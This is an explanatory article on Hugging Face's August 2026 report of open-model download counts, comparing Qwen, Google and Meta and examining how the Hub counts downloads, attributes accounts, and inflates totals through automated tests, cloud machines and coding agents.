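# Hugging Face's August 2026 download counts for Qwen, Google and Meta open models

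## What are open models, and where do people download them?

On August 14, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, published a report on downloads from its platform that year. It counted about 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, 418 million of Google's models and 227 million of Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). At the same time, Alibaba said in an emailed statement that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads, as Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Following one model from its publisher to the people who run it helps show what these figures measure.

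### One model and its copies

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a short description of how to combine them. Training sets their values. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Anthropic's Claude models are closed because the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers see only the answers.

"Open" means less for AI models than "open source" does for ordinary software. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also uses "open" for models whose weights can be downloaded. It compares sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the formal definition of open source, asks for. Developers can therefore run and alter an open model, but they usually can't rebuild it from scratch.

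Alibaba's Qwen team released one example, Qwen3.8-27B, on the same Friday as the Hugging Face report. The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters, which take up roughly 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The model's Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and resell it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, with 2.4 trillion parameters, has a stricter licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026), a business that sells access to that model or builds an AI work assistant on it needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million in any twelve months. Both count as open models here because anyone can download their weights.

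Alibaba's copy of Qwen3.8-27B is in a repository on the Hub, which is Hugging Face's website and the servers behind it. Hugging Face describes repositories in its documentation as version-controlled folders. A model's repository consists of the model's files and a page describing it. This one is named Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. The part before the slash is the account, or named publisher, and the part after it is the model. An account can belong to a person or an organization, and a large company may have several.

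A developer can fetch the model with one line of code, without visiting its web page. Qwen lists commands for several programs on the repository's page. With vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, the developer types "vllm serve" and the repository's name. If the files are not yet on the machine, vLLM requests them from the Hub, stores them in a local folder and starts the model. Hugging Face counts one download when its servers receive the request for a particular file, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A download in these statistics is therefore a counted request, not a person or an installation, and it need not lead to any use of the model.

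Fifty-four gigabytes is more than most personal computers can hold in memory, so other people publish smaller versions. One of these is *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* from Unsloth, an account that specializes in compressed and ready-to-train builds of other publishers' models. "FP8" means that each weight takes up 8 bits instead of 16. This compression, called quantization, cuts the files to about half the size but makes the weights less precise. The text on Unsloth's page is nearly word for word Qwen's own, including the "we" who introduce Qwen3.8, so a hurried visitor could take it for an Alibaba page. But it belongs to a different account and lists Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B as the "base model". It also has its own counter, which stood at 2,317 downloads for the preceding month, and downloads of this version are not added to the count for Alibaba's repository.

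Unsloth's build is a derivative model, meaning one made from another model by further training, merging, compression or conversion. Some makers of derivatives take much more care than others. According to a page that FriendliAI hosts, the maker of another compressed Qwen3.8-27B ran it on four consumer graphics cards and confirmed that it produced coherent answers, but did not benchmark it against the original.

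The August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on the Hub, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. The same passage ranked Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Outsiders make most of these derivatives. *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's secondhand summary of the same report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Qwen itself published 54 of them.

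The number of Qwen derivatives depends on who is counting and how. Alibaba puts it at more than 300,000. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with the Qwen tag. Download totals can vary for a similar reason, since a total for "Qwen" could cover only Alibaba's own repositories or also include copies like Unsloth's.

### The three publishers

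A model family is all the models that a developer publishes under one name. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, first released models in its Qwen family openly in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). The family now has more than 460 models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Alibaba's strategy as extending Qwen across sizes, tasks and kinds of data, with frequent updates, rather than building it around a single flagship. Qwen's total can therefore include downloads by a developer who wants a small model for a phone and by another who wants a large one for a data center.

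Google's current open family is Gemma. Google's best-known models, Gemini, are closed and are not included in these counts. Google also has many older research models on the Hub, the most famous of which is BERT, from 2018. Programs use BERT to classify text or compare the meaning of sentences, not to chat. Its standard version has about 110 million parameters, and Qwen3.8-27B has about 245 times as many.

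Meta's main open family is Llama, which for some years was the default choice for building on an open model. By mid-August Meta had released another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is listed as a competitor in the benchmark table on the Qwen3.8-27B page. Meta also has older research models on the Hub, such as RoBERTa, a 2019 reworking of BERT, and some of them are under the account of its former Facebook research organization.

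"Meta's models" therefore covers more than Llama. The August report counted 151,448 derivatives for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Qwen's count was 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times that of the Llama repositories, which implies about 58,000 derivatives for Meta and about 32,000 for Llama. Roughly 45% of the models that people have built on Meta's work therefore descend from something other than Llama. Comparing Qwen with Llama is different from comparing Alibaba with Meta, even if the ranking comes out the same.

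### Where the files are

The Hub is the largest distributor of open models, and it has grown quickly. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Hugging Face's autumn report, users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, and by the end of November the Hub held more than 3 million public models, a million datasets and 1.5 million demonstration apps. Hugging Face runs the Hub but publishes few of the models on it, and it has no model family competing with those of Alibaba, Google and Meta.

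ModelScope is a model-hosting site like the Hub, but Alibaba owns it and its users are mainly in China. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B on both sites at the same time. Because Alibaba both publishes Qwen and counts the downloads on ModelScope, an outsider has less reason to take ModelScope's total on trust than Hugging Face's, though this is no evidence that the count is wrong.

Developers have other routes as well:

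| Place | Who runs it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub | Hugging Face | Models, datasets and demonstration apps from anyone with an account |
| ModelScope | Alibaba | The same kind of hosting, used mainly in China |
| Kaggle | Google | Data-science competitions and notebooks, along with model files |
| Ollama | The company of that name | A program for running models on one's own computer, with its own library of models |
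| Company clouds | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Models that customers run on rented machines |

The routes in the table overlap. Qwen's page on the Hub includes a command for Docker, a widely used tool for packaging software. The address in that command begins with hf.co, Hugging Face's short address, so a developer who runs it downloads the model from the Hub. A notebook on Kaggle can also load the model by its Hub name, and the request then goes to Hugging Face rather than Kaggle's model library.

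Each platform counts its own downloads, and no register combines the counts. If a developer downloads the same model from the Hub and from ModelScope, both sites record it. If a company downloads the files once and copies them to a thousand internal machines, the Hub records one download. Hugging Face's three August figures cover only the Hub, not ModelScope, as CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) points out, while Alibaba's figure of 3 billion covers several platforms.

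### Why anyone cites the totals

A company that gives a model away has no sales figures for it, so laboratories of every size cite downloads, the nearest public substitute. When Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Seattle, announced a partnership with Hugging Face, it mentioned more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets from the Hub since spring 2024. An eWeek journalist interprets Alibaba's free 27B model as a way to win customers, since developers can build products around Qwen at no cost and those whose products grow end up paying for Alibaba's cloud service or negotiating a licence for the bigger model. Alibaba has not announced such a plan, though it would fit the way the company has split its licences.

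Investors and journalists also watch download counts. Rai explains that developers use open models as parts for other products, so their choice of model shows which technology they are building on, and download totals have become one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China.

Governments have a stake in that race, and some have a more direct stake in open models. A ministry that holds the weights can adapt a model to local data and run it on domestic hardware, under its own laws and without a foreign company's cloud. Hugging Face gives the example of South Korea, where a national program that began in 2025 chose five organizations, including LG's AI laboratory, to produce competitive domestic models. Download counts are one indication of demand for such models.

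The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported the August totals on August 16, and CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, republished the article the next day. *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-affiliated Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He took the figures as a sign that adoption of Chinese models is speeding up despite American export controls. The totals alone do not establish this, though he may well be right, because they do not show which countries the requests came from, and a single total for one period cannot show acceleration.

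### Downloading a model or calling it

Most people who use AI never download a model. They use one over the internet, through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider commonly charges by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. eWeek gives a price of $2 per million input tokens for the largest Qwen3.8 model on Alibaba's cloud. Someone who downloads the weights pays Alibaba nothing per request but has to supply the hardware and keep it running.

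A developer can offer the same model both as a download and through a hosted service. On the Hub page for Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen suggests Qwen Cloud, its paid service, to readers who do not want to maintain their own machines, and says a hosted version was due to follow there. The download figures do not include requests to such a service. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* notes that the August counts cover activity on the Hub but miss API traffic and private deployments. A hosting company might download Qwen3.8-27B once, serve it to a million paying customers, and add only one download to Hugging Face's count.

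## What did the Hugging Face report count?

The three totals come from *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, which Hugging Face published on its blog. Hugging Face also published a spring edition on March 17, 2026, and an autumn edition on November 30. It credits the autumn edition to Ian Reynolds, Avijit Ghosh, Brigitte Tousignant, Adina Yakefu and others. Press accounts of the summer edition credit only the company.

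### What the report set out to describe

Hugging Face announced the report in an X post, which the Chinese-language aggregator traeai (2026) copied. According to the post, frontier models are getting larger while small models still dominate real-world use. Qwen leads among models people run on their own machines, with Gemma second, and AI agents are becoming a major force on the Hub. The post has no ranking of companies by downloads.

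Tencent Tech wrote the fullest press account, which the Chinese finance site 华尔街见闻 republished as *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (roughly, "In the past seven months, American open models copied China's homework"). The 2.045 billion figure appears in a passage about how each laboratory's downloads divide between small and large models. The passage covers ten publishers (Qwen, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and Meta), from which most news stories picked three.

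The report, which uses Hub data, also tracked the platform's growth. Between January and August, public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million and datasets from 711,000 to one million, according to *State of Open Models in 2026*, a commentary on the findings by the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

Some of the report's download figures are lifetime totals, and others cover only 2026. For instance, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, whereas Qwen's 2.045 billion downloads are for 2026 only. The difference matters for older publishers such as Google, whose BERT has been on the Hub for years and would look much bigger beside Qwen in a lifetime count.

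About 1.5% of repositories (some 44,000) account for 99.2% of downloads. Moving a few popular repositories from one publisher to another can therefore greatly change both publishers' totals.

### The three totals

| Publisher | Downloads from the Hub in 2026 | Qwen's total divided by this one | Monthly average over seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2,045 million | 1 | 292 million |
| Google | 418 million | 4.9 | 60 million |
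| Meta | 227 million | 9.0 | 32 million |

Google's and Meta's models together have 645 million downloads, a little under a third of Qwen's total. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's count at about 55 times that of Moonshot AI, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models. That ratio implies about 37 million downloads for Moonshot.

A single small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the same seven months. That is more than twice as many as Google and Meta combined, and about three quarters as many as the whole Qwen family, so Qwen, Google and Meta are not the top three on the Hub. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a program can compare the meanings of two sentences by comparing their numbers. TNW calls Qwen the world's most downloaded open model, which is true of Qwen as a family, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a much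 better candidate for the most downloaded single model.

TNW also reports a total of 2,061 million downloads for Qwen "including every repository", so the 2,045 million figure must leave some repositories out. The difference is only 16 million downloads, or 0.8%, but whatever filter Hugging Face used may have removed a larger share of another publisher's downloads.

### January to July

Press accounts differ on the period covered. eWeek gives it as the first seven months of 2026, while The AI Wire describes activity from January through August. CCPIT says "in 2026" and TNW says "this year", without giving an end date.

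"January to August" most likely means the seven months from the beginning of January to the beginning of August. It can't include all of August, because Hugging Face published the report on August 14. theCUBE Research writes "between January and August" about the number of repositories and "the seven-month measurement period" about downloads. According to Tencent Tech's article, the report's data on AI agents also run to July, and its list of very large models converted for home use comes from a July snapshot of the Hub. January to July is therefore well supported, although only eWeek explicitly applies it to all three totals.

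The "six months" comes from a different source, the Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026). It reported that Alibaba's models had gathered more than 3 billion downloads "in the past six months", then gave Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million as Hugging Face figures for 2026. In the Global Times, Zhang attributed the 3 billion to the Hugging Face report and placed Google's and Meta's downloads "in the same period", meaning the six months. Dividing the article's numbers gives Qwen a lead of about 7 to 1 over Google and 13 to 1 over Meta, while Hugging Face's own totals give 4.9 to 1 and 9 to 1.

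Choosing the wrong period changes the monthly averages but leaves the ratios between publishers alone:

| Period assumed | Qwen per month | Google per month | Meta per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 341 million | 70 million | 38 million |
| Seven months (January to July) | 292 million | 60 million | 32 million |
| Seven and a half months (to mid-August) | 273 million | 56 million | 30 million |

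The averages are useful for comparing the report with other counts, most of which cover a single month, but they don't describe a typical month well if downloads rose or fell during the year.

### Which accounts count as Google and Meta?

The Hub has no field for the company behind an account. Gemma and many of Google's research models are under google, while BERT is under google-bert. Meta publishes Llama under meta-llama, older research models under facebook, and RoBERTa under FacebookAI. Anyone totaling downloads for Google or Meta has to decide which of these accounts to include.

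Press coverage of the August report does not give Hugging Face's counting rule, but the totals can help narrow it down when compared with a separate count of downloads for some of the individual accounts. On April 29, 2026, the software company MoClaw took the 1,000 most downloaded models from the Hub's public interface and added up their downloads by account name. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* gives 399.4 million downloads for Qwen, 104.2 million for google and 29.6 million for meta-llama.

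MoClaw labels these numbers "lifetime" downloads, which can't be right. It lists 317.7 million for sentence-transformers, the account that publishes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but that model alone had 1.55 billion downloads between January and July. If 317.7 million were the account's lifetime total in late April, more than 1.2 billion of those downloads would have had to come in the next three months. The numbers make sense as downloads over the preceding 30 days, a period for which the Hub routinely publishes counts. MoClaw's commentary also puts Qwen's lead over meta-llama at "about 6×", but its own figures give 13.5×. The underlying numbers still come straight from the Hub and are good enough for a rough comparison.

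In MoClaw's April figures, the google account had 104 million downloads in a month. The August report's total for Google was 418 million over seven months, or about 60 million a month. April may have been a busy month, since Qwen's downloads were also above their average, by 37%. Scaling the google account down by the same proportion gives about 76 million a month, or 533 million over seven months, which is still well above the report's total. MoClaw also left out any model below the top 1,000, so the account's real total was higher.

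If this is right, the August total for Google doesn't cover everything under the google account, and it is very unlikely to include BERT, which is under a different account. Hugging Face may have counted only Gemma and a few related models, or only repositories that state the model's parameter count. The second possibility would fit the report's focus on model size, and theCUBE Research says that its lifetime breakdown by size used only such repositories. It would also explain why Qwen has two totals. Nearly all of Qwen's models are recent and come in file formats from which the Hub can read the parameter count automatically, so this filter would exclude almost none of Qwen's downloads. It could exclude many more of Google's, because some of Google's older research models come only in older formats.

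It is less clear which models Meta's total includes, but Llama is certainly among them. 华尔街见闻 reports that 9% of Meta's downloads, about 20 million, went to models above 70 billion parameters, and Meta's widely used models of that size are Llamas. At April's rate, meta-llama alone would reach 207 million downloads in seven months, leaving 20 million of the report's 227 million for everything else Meta has published. With the same adjustment for a busy April, meta-llama would reach about 152 million, leaving 75 million. In either case, Llama probably makes up most of the total. Some older research models may be included too, but the remainder is too small to cover many popular ones.

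This is odd because "Meta" covers much more than Llama in the report's count of derivatives. Hugging Face may have used a narrower definition of Meta for downloads than for derivatives, or the older models may have many derivatives but few downloads of their own. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right.

### How much one old model can change

For example, the public total for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 over the same seven months is 1.55 billion downloads. Counting by account credits these to sentence-transformers. But the model was trained from one published by nreimers, the personal account of the researcher Nils Reimers, who had made that earlier model by removing half the layers from Microsoft's MiniLM. A count that traced models back to the company where they originated would credit the same downloads to Microsoft, giving it at least 1.55 billion, which is 3.7 times Google's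 total and close behind Qwen's.

To match Qwen, Google would need another 1,627 million downloads from the models missing from its total over the seven months, or 232 million a month. That is slightly more than all-MiniLM-L6-v2 received. BERT alone is unlikely to account for that many, but Google has other popular older models, and other people have built many models from BERT.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) offers a way to estimate the whole group. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run outlet that takes its numbers from Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's download statistics. It credits each download to the publisher of the original model, which it finds by tracing the "base model" links that uploaders declare back to the first model. An older text classifier such as BERT would be expected to fall outside the group it tracks as language models. Among models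 outside that group, nreimers came first in September 2026 with 258 million downloads, followed by Google with 199 million and BAAI, a Chinese research institute known for its embedding models, with 168 million.

At 199 million a month, Google would gain 1,393 million downloads in seven months. Adding these to the report's 418 million gives about 1,811 million, and the ratio of Qwen's downloads to Google's would fall from 4.9 to about 1.1.

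That calculation favors Google because it includes models that other people built from BERT but leaves out those built from Qwen. It may also count some of Google's older models twice, if a few of them are already in the 418 million. A fairer comparison uses the same rule for both companies. In The Stochastic Parrot's September count of language models, Meta had 40.8 million downloads, or 4.6% of the total. That puts the total at about 887 million and Qwen's 51% share at roughly 452 million. Google had 199 million from its models other than Gemma. Adding the August report's average of 60 million a month as an estimate for Gemma brings Google to 259 million, so Qwen leads by about 1.7 to 1.

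Even this is approximate, because the 60 million excludes other people's copies of Gemma and the 452 million excludes Qwen's own embedding models. Including them would raise both numbers. Qwen remains first in each version of the count. But the ratio of 4.9 depends heavily on leaving out Google's older models, so using it to compare the two companies' entire output on the Hub overstates the gap.

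Meta has less to gain. It would need another 260 million downloads a month to match Qwen, but it had fewer than 168 million outside language models in September, since it was not among the top three there. To overtake Google's 418 million, it would need only 191 million more over the seven months, or about 27 million a month, which RoBERTa and Meta's other research models could plausibly provide. But a count that included those models should also add BERT to Google's total, which would probably put Google ahead again.

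The comparison is also uneven on Alibaba's side, because "Qwen" is one model family, while "Google" and "Meta" are companies. Alibaba has other accounts on the Hub. One of them, Alibaba-NLP, publishes models for searching and comparing text and was among the twelve most downloaded in MoClaw's snapshot. If the August total covers only the Qwen account, as the name suggests, a total for all of Alibaba would be higher.

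### Do other people's copies count towards Qwen?

Qwen's download count almost certainly excludes versions of Qwen uploaded by other accounts, although the evidence is indirect. The August report ranks Unsloth separately from Qwen as a source of derivatives, even though many of Unsloth's builds are versions of Qwen. This suggests that Hugging Face counted by account, at least in that part of the report.

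The download numbers also imply that Qwen's wider total, the one "including every repository", covers only Qwen's own repositories. According to 华尔街见闻, Qwen models in the GGUF format draw about 39.6 million downloads a month, which would be 277 million over seven months. The wider total is only 16 million above the narrower one. If outside copies accounted for that difference, outside GGUF versions could have had at most 2.3 million downloads a month. The other 94% of GGUF downloads would then have gone to the 54 versions that, by The AI Wire's count, Qwen publishes itself, which is implausible.

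Hugging Face could still conceivably have included the outside copies in the 2,045 million, but MoClaw's snapshot makes this hard to believe. Qwen's own account had 399 million downloads in the 30 days to late April, more than the 292 million a month in the August report. If outside copies made up much of the 292 million, Qwen's own downloads in the other months must have been even further below the April level.

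If copies on other accounts made up the same share of Qwen's downloads from January to July as they did in September, including them would raise Qwen's total for those months from 2,045 million to about 3.3 billion. The September share was 38% of the downloads that The Stochastic Parrot credited to Qwen. The estimate is close to the figure that Alibaba announced, but Alibaba described its figure as a count across platforms, so the resemblance may well be a coincidence.

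Other accounts' copies made up 70% of the downloads credited to the French company Mistral, but only 8% of those credited to OpenAI's open models. If each company had 100 million downloads including copies, a count by account would give Mistral 30 million and OpenAI 92 million. Either rule is valid, depending on whether the reader wants to know whose repositories developers visit or who trained the models they download.

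Downloads of GGUF versions allow a partial check on the ranking of Qwen, Google and Meta. Qwen's GGUF versions get 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's, so Gemma's get a little over 20 million and Llama's somewhat under 8 million. Adding these to the August averages gives about 332 million a month for Qwen, 80 million for Google and 40 million for Meta. The ratio of Qwen's downloads to Google's falls from 4.9 to about 4.2, and the ratio to Meta's falls from 9 to a little over 8. The true change would be smaller, because the publishers' own GGUF files are already in their totals. GGUF copies therefore matter much less to the ranking than the treatment of BERT.

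Chipmakers' uploads further complicate counting downloads by account. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in 2026, more than any other organization, and many of those models are tuned to run well on the company's own chips. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model of that size during the period, according to 华尔街见闻. Most of the American releases above 100 billion parameters started from Chinese models. When a developer downloads AMD's conversion of a Chinese model, the download is counted under AMD, an American company, rather than under the Chinese laboratory that trained the model.

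## How does Hugging Face record a download?

### Which requests count

Hugging Face records a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files in its repository, which it calls query files. A repository can contain dozens of files, and a program that loads the model requests many of them from the Hub. If every request counted, a model whose weights were split into fifteen files would gain fifteen downloads each time someone fetched it. For most models the query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's structure. Programs need it to put the weights together, so they request it however many weight files there are.

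When a developer starts Qwen3.8-27B with vLLM for the first time, the request for config.json adds one to the repository's download count. The requests for the 54 gigabytes of weights don't add to it, so the download still counts if the connection breaks halfway through them.

Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which retrieve a file's contents, and HEAD requests, which retrieve only details such as its size and version. A program can therefore add to a model's count without downloading any of the model. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that when a program requests a file through the company's download library, the library normally sends a HEAD request first to check whether the publisher has changed the file, even if it is already on the machine. The library skips this check if the developer has switched it to offline mode or requested an exact version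 that is already on the disk.

Some kinds of model have their own rules for counting downloads. Software library developers can propose a rule, and the code that defines most of these rules is public. For models in the format of NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit, every file ending in .nemo counts. GGUF files also count individually because each one is a complete model, and a GGUF repository often contains the same model at several levels of compression. Most people download one file, which adds one to the count, but someone who copies a repository with ten GGUF files adds ten.

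Hugging Face uses a more complicated rule for image generators built with its diffusers library, because people download them in two ways. Programs that use the library request an index file, and Hugging Face counts that request as a download. Users of other image programs often download the weights by hand from the repository's top folder, so Hugging Face also counts requests for weight files there. It doesn't count requests for weight files in subfolders, because the library fetches those too and the same download would be counted twice.

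The rules can also miss downloads. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a repository's count can stay at zero however often people fetch its weights, either because the repository has no recognized query file or because its users run custom code that requests only the weights.

For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. The published rule for models has no such window, and *Publisher Analytics* says the download figures Hugging Face gives publishers are "not deduplicated by user", so one person can add any number of downloads.

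Publishers can buy a log of the requests made to their own repositories. Each line shows the type of request, the country and a scrambled user ID or internet address. Alibaba could use its log to estimate how many different people download Qwen, but not Gemma.

### The last 30 days and all time

Outside analysts collect their numbers from the Hub's public interface, which gives two totals for each model. The field named "downloads" covers only the last 30 days. A reply in *Model download statistics* (2025) explains this to a researcher who had noticed OpenAI's Whisper small losing downloads overnight. Such falls are normal, because older downloads drop out of the count. If a model gets 10,000 downloads on its first day and none afterwards, the 30-day figure stays at 10,000 for a month and then drops to zero.

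A separate field, "downloadsAllTime", gives the total since the repository's creation. It stays at 10,000 in the same example, and one would expect it never to fall. In June 2026 it did. The developer who started the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) had recorded the field for three models:

| Model | June 8 | June 13 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
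| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

People presumably kept downloading these models during those five days, so more downloads probably disappeared than the table shows. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue the team was working on, but didn't give the cause.

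The fault occurred during the seven months that the August report covers. Hugging Face has daily records and did not need to rely on the public field, so its totals may be unaffected. Even if the fault did affect them, a correction of this size would not change the ranking. Taking 10.4% off Qwen's 2,045 million downloads leaves about 1,832 million, still 4.4 times Google's uncorrected total.

The public interface gives no daily download history for other people's models. To get a seven-month total, an analyst has to save the 30-day figure about once a month and add up the results, or subtract an earlier all-time figure from a later one. The second method works only if Hugging Face has not revised either figure.

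### Three users, three counts

Suppose that a person downloads a model once and runs it for a year, an automated test downloads it again 200 times a day, and a company downloads it once and copies the files to 1,000 machines. Suppose also that Hugging Face counts a HEAD request and the transfer that follows it as one download. Read literally, its rule would count them as two, which would double some of the download counts in these examples.

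| What happens | Count for the first 30 days | Count for the year |
|---|---|---|
| The person's program reads the local files without contacting the Hub | 1 | 1 |
| The person's program checks the Hub at each of 250 starts during the year | about 21 | 250 |
| The automated test fetches the model 200 times a day | 6,000 | 73,000 |
| The company copies the files and its machines never contact the Hub | 1 | 1 |
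| Each of the company's 1,000 machines fetches the model once from the Hub | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of downloads recorded for the person depends on the software they use. A program that opens a GGUF file directly from disk adds none after the first day, and from the second month on, the 30-day figure no longer includes this person. A script that loads the model through Hugging Face's library every working morning adds about 250 downloads over the year, even though the model was transferred over the network only once. If the script starts once and runs all year, it adds one download.

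The automated test might only load the model and check that it returns an answer. Software teams run such tests whenever someone changes the code, often on a blank machine that their system deletes afterwards. This one test adds 73,000 downloads a year, as many as 73,000 people who each download the model once. Between January and July 2026 it would have added 42,400, so about 5,400 such tests could produce Meta's entire total for those months.

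Applying the five-minute rule for datasets here might not lower the count. Two hundred fetches spread evenly over a day are 7.2 minutes apart, so each would still count. If the team instead ran the tests in ten batches of twenty, all from one internet address, the rule would cut the daily count from 200 to 10.

The company's count also depends on how its machines get the model. If an engineer changes the setup so that each machine fetches its own copy, the count rises from 1 to 1,000 with no new customers. The count may exceed 1 even if the machines use copied files, because loading them through Hugging Face's library in its usual mode can send a HEAD request to the Hub at each start.

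### Why small models get so many downloads

Rented cloud machines raise counts in much the same way as automated tests. A business may start 50 machines each morning and delete them at night to save money. If each machine downloads the model when it starts, the business adds 1,500 downloads in 30 days. A business that keeps the same 50 machines running adds only 50.

Whether a team prevents repeated downloads depends on the model's size. Downloading Qwen3.8-27B 200 times a day would transfer 10.8 terabytes and fill a one-gigabit-per-second connection for 24 hours, so the team would have a strong reason to keep a local copy. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is less than 100 megabytes, so the same connection could download it 200 times in under three minutes, and few teams would take an afternoon to set up a cache for it.

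How people download models probably explains part of the gap between small and large models in the August report, though small models also run on cheaper hardware and suit more routine jobs. Among models of known size on the Hub, those under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion have 1%, 华尔街见闻 reports. The same habits could affect a comparison between companies, because a publisher whose models are small enough for routine tests will get more requests than one with the same number of users and much larger models.

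Local caches and internal mirrors lower the download count relative to use. A cache keeps files on one machine, while a mirror is an organization's private copy of a repository, from which its own machines fetch the model. Large firms and public bodies with closed networks have the most reason to use mirrors, so the count likely understates use most for the organizations that run models on the largest scale.

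### How much of the traffic is automated?

Hugging Face doesn't publish the share of downloads that comes from automated systems, but several numbers suggest that it is large.

Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took a snapshot of the 3,000 most downloaded models on July 9. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample. If this is the usual 30-day figure, the model was downloaded about 99 times a second on average, or roughly twenty times a month for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025. Many requests come from people without accounts, but it is hard to see how people downloading the model by hand could produce that many.

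Hugging Face's Python library, *huggingface-hub*, also had about twenty installations per user, or 256.2 million in the 30 days to late May 2026, according to pepy.tech. That count includes automated test traffic, according to the same page. A developer typically installs a library once for each project, while a test system that starts from a blank machine may install it every time it runs. Much of the software that requests models therefore probably runs on machines that last for minutes or hours.

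Comparing the Hub's ordinary download count with a count of unique downloads gives a rough idea of how often requests repeat. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, puts the Hub's cumulative total at 1.7 billion unique downloads. By the ordinary count, the fifty most downloaded publishers alone had 36.45 billion on October 1, 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. They accounted for 80.22% of all downloads, so the full total was about 45 billion, or about 27 times the unique count. This ratio doesn't show what share of requests come from machines, because the two counts may cover different dates, the unique count may exclude more than repeats, and a person who reloads a model every day also creates repeats. But the gap is too large for the ordinary count to be close to the number of users.

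Hugging Face's own services have also added to the count. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee answered that the site's hosted service for running models loaded them in a way that raised the counter, and offered to look into excluding those loads.

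A single model's download count is sometimes high enough to look like an error. On the page of an audio model from MIT, a user called llama-anon asked whether 758 million downloads in one month was a counter error. That count averages about 292 requests a second and is 1.8 times the August report's seven-month total for Google. One badly configured system requesting the file in a loop could equally have caused it. Some analysts remove such outliers before comparing publishers.

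Coding agents are a newer source of automated requests. These are programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision. The August report describes them as an emerging direct source of Hub traffic, according to The AI Wire. Since April 2026, Hugging Face's Python library has attached a label to requests that come from an agent, and Hugging Face (2026) publishes each agent's share of the labeled traffic. These were the largest in June:

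| Agent | Share of requests | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| Codex | 19.8% | 18.5% |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Agents that had not registered a name | 37.7% | 35.2% |

Users of Cursor's command-line agent each sent about 1.6 times as many requests as the average agent user. In May the ratio was 2.2, which suggests that a fairly small group was running heavy automated jobs. Other monthly changes are hard to interpret. Claude Code's share went from 68% in April to 6% in May and 24% in June, but Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the introduction of the labels rather than relative use.

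The dataset gives shares without totals, but its description includes the phrase "tens of millions of requests so far", which puts an upper limit on the agents' contribution. Friedman's 3,000 models had about 2.8 billion downloads in his snapshot, or roughly 8.4 billion over three months at that rate. If agents had sent 100 million labeled requests from April to June, and every one had counted as a download, those requests would have made up about 1.2% of the three-month total. The real share must be lower, because agents also search the Hub, upload datasets and start training jobs.

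Labeled agents can therefore account for very little of Qwen's total in the August report. The labels miss some agent traffic, including requests that bypass the Python library. They would probably also miss a test that an agent writes and a server runs every night, because the library detects an agent from the settings of the machine it is running on at the time. Most automated downloads are much more likely to come from ordinary test systems and cloud machines, which have been fetching models for years.

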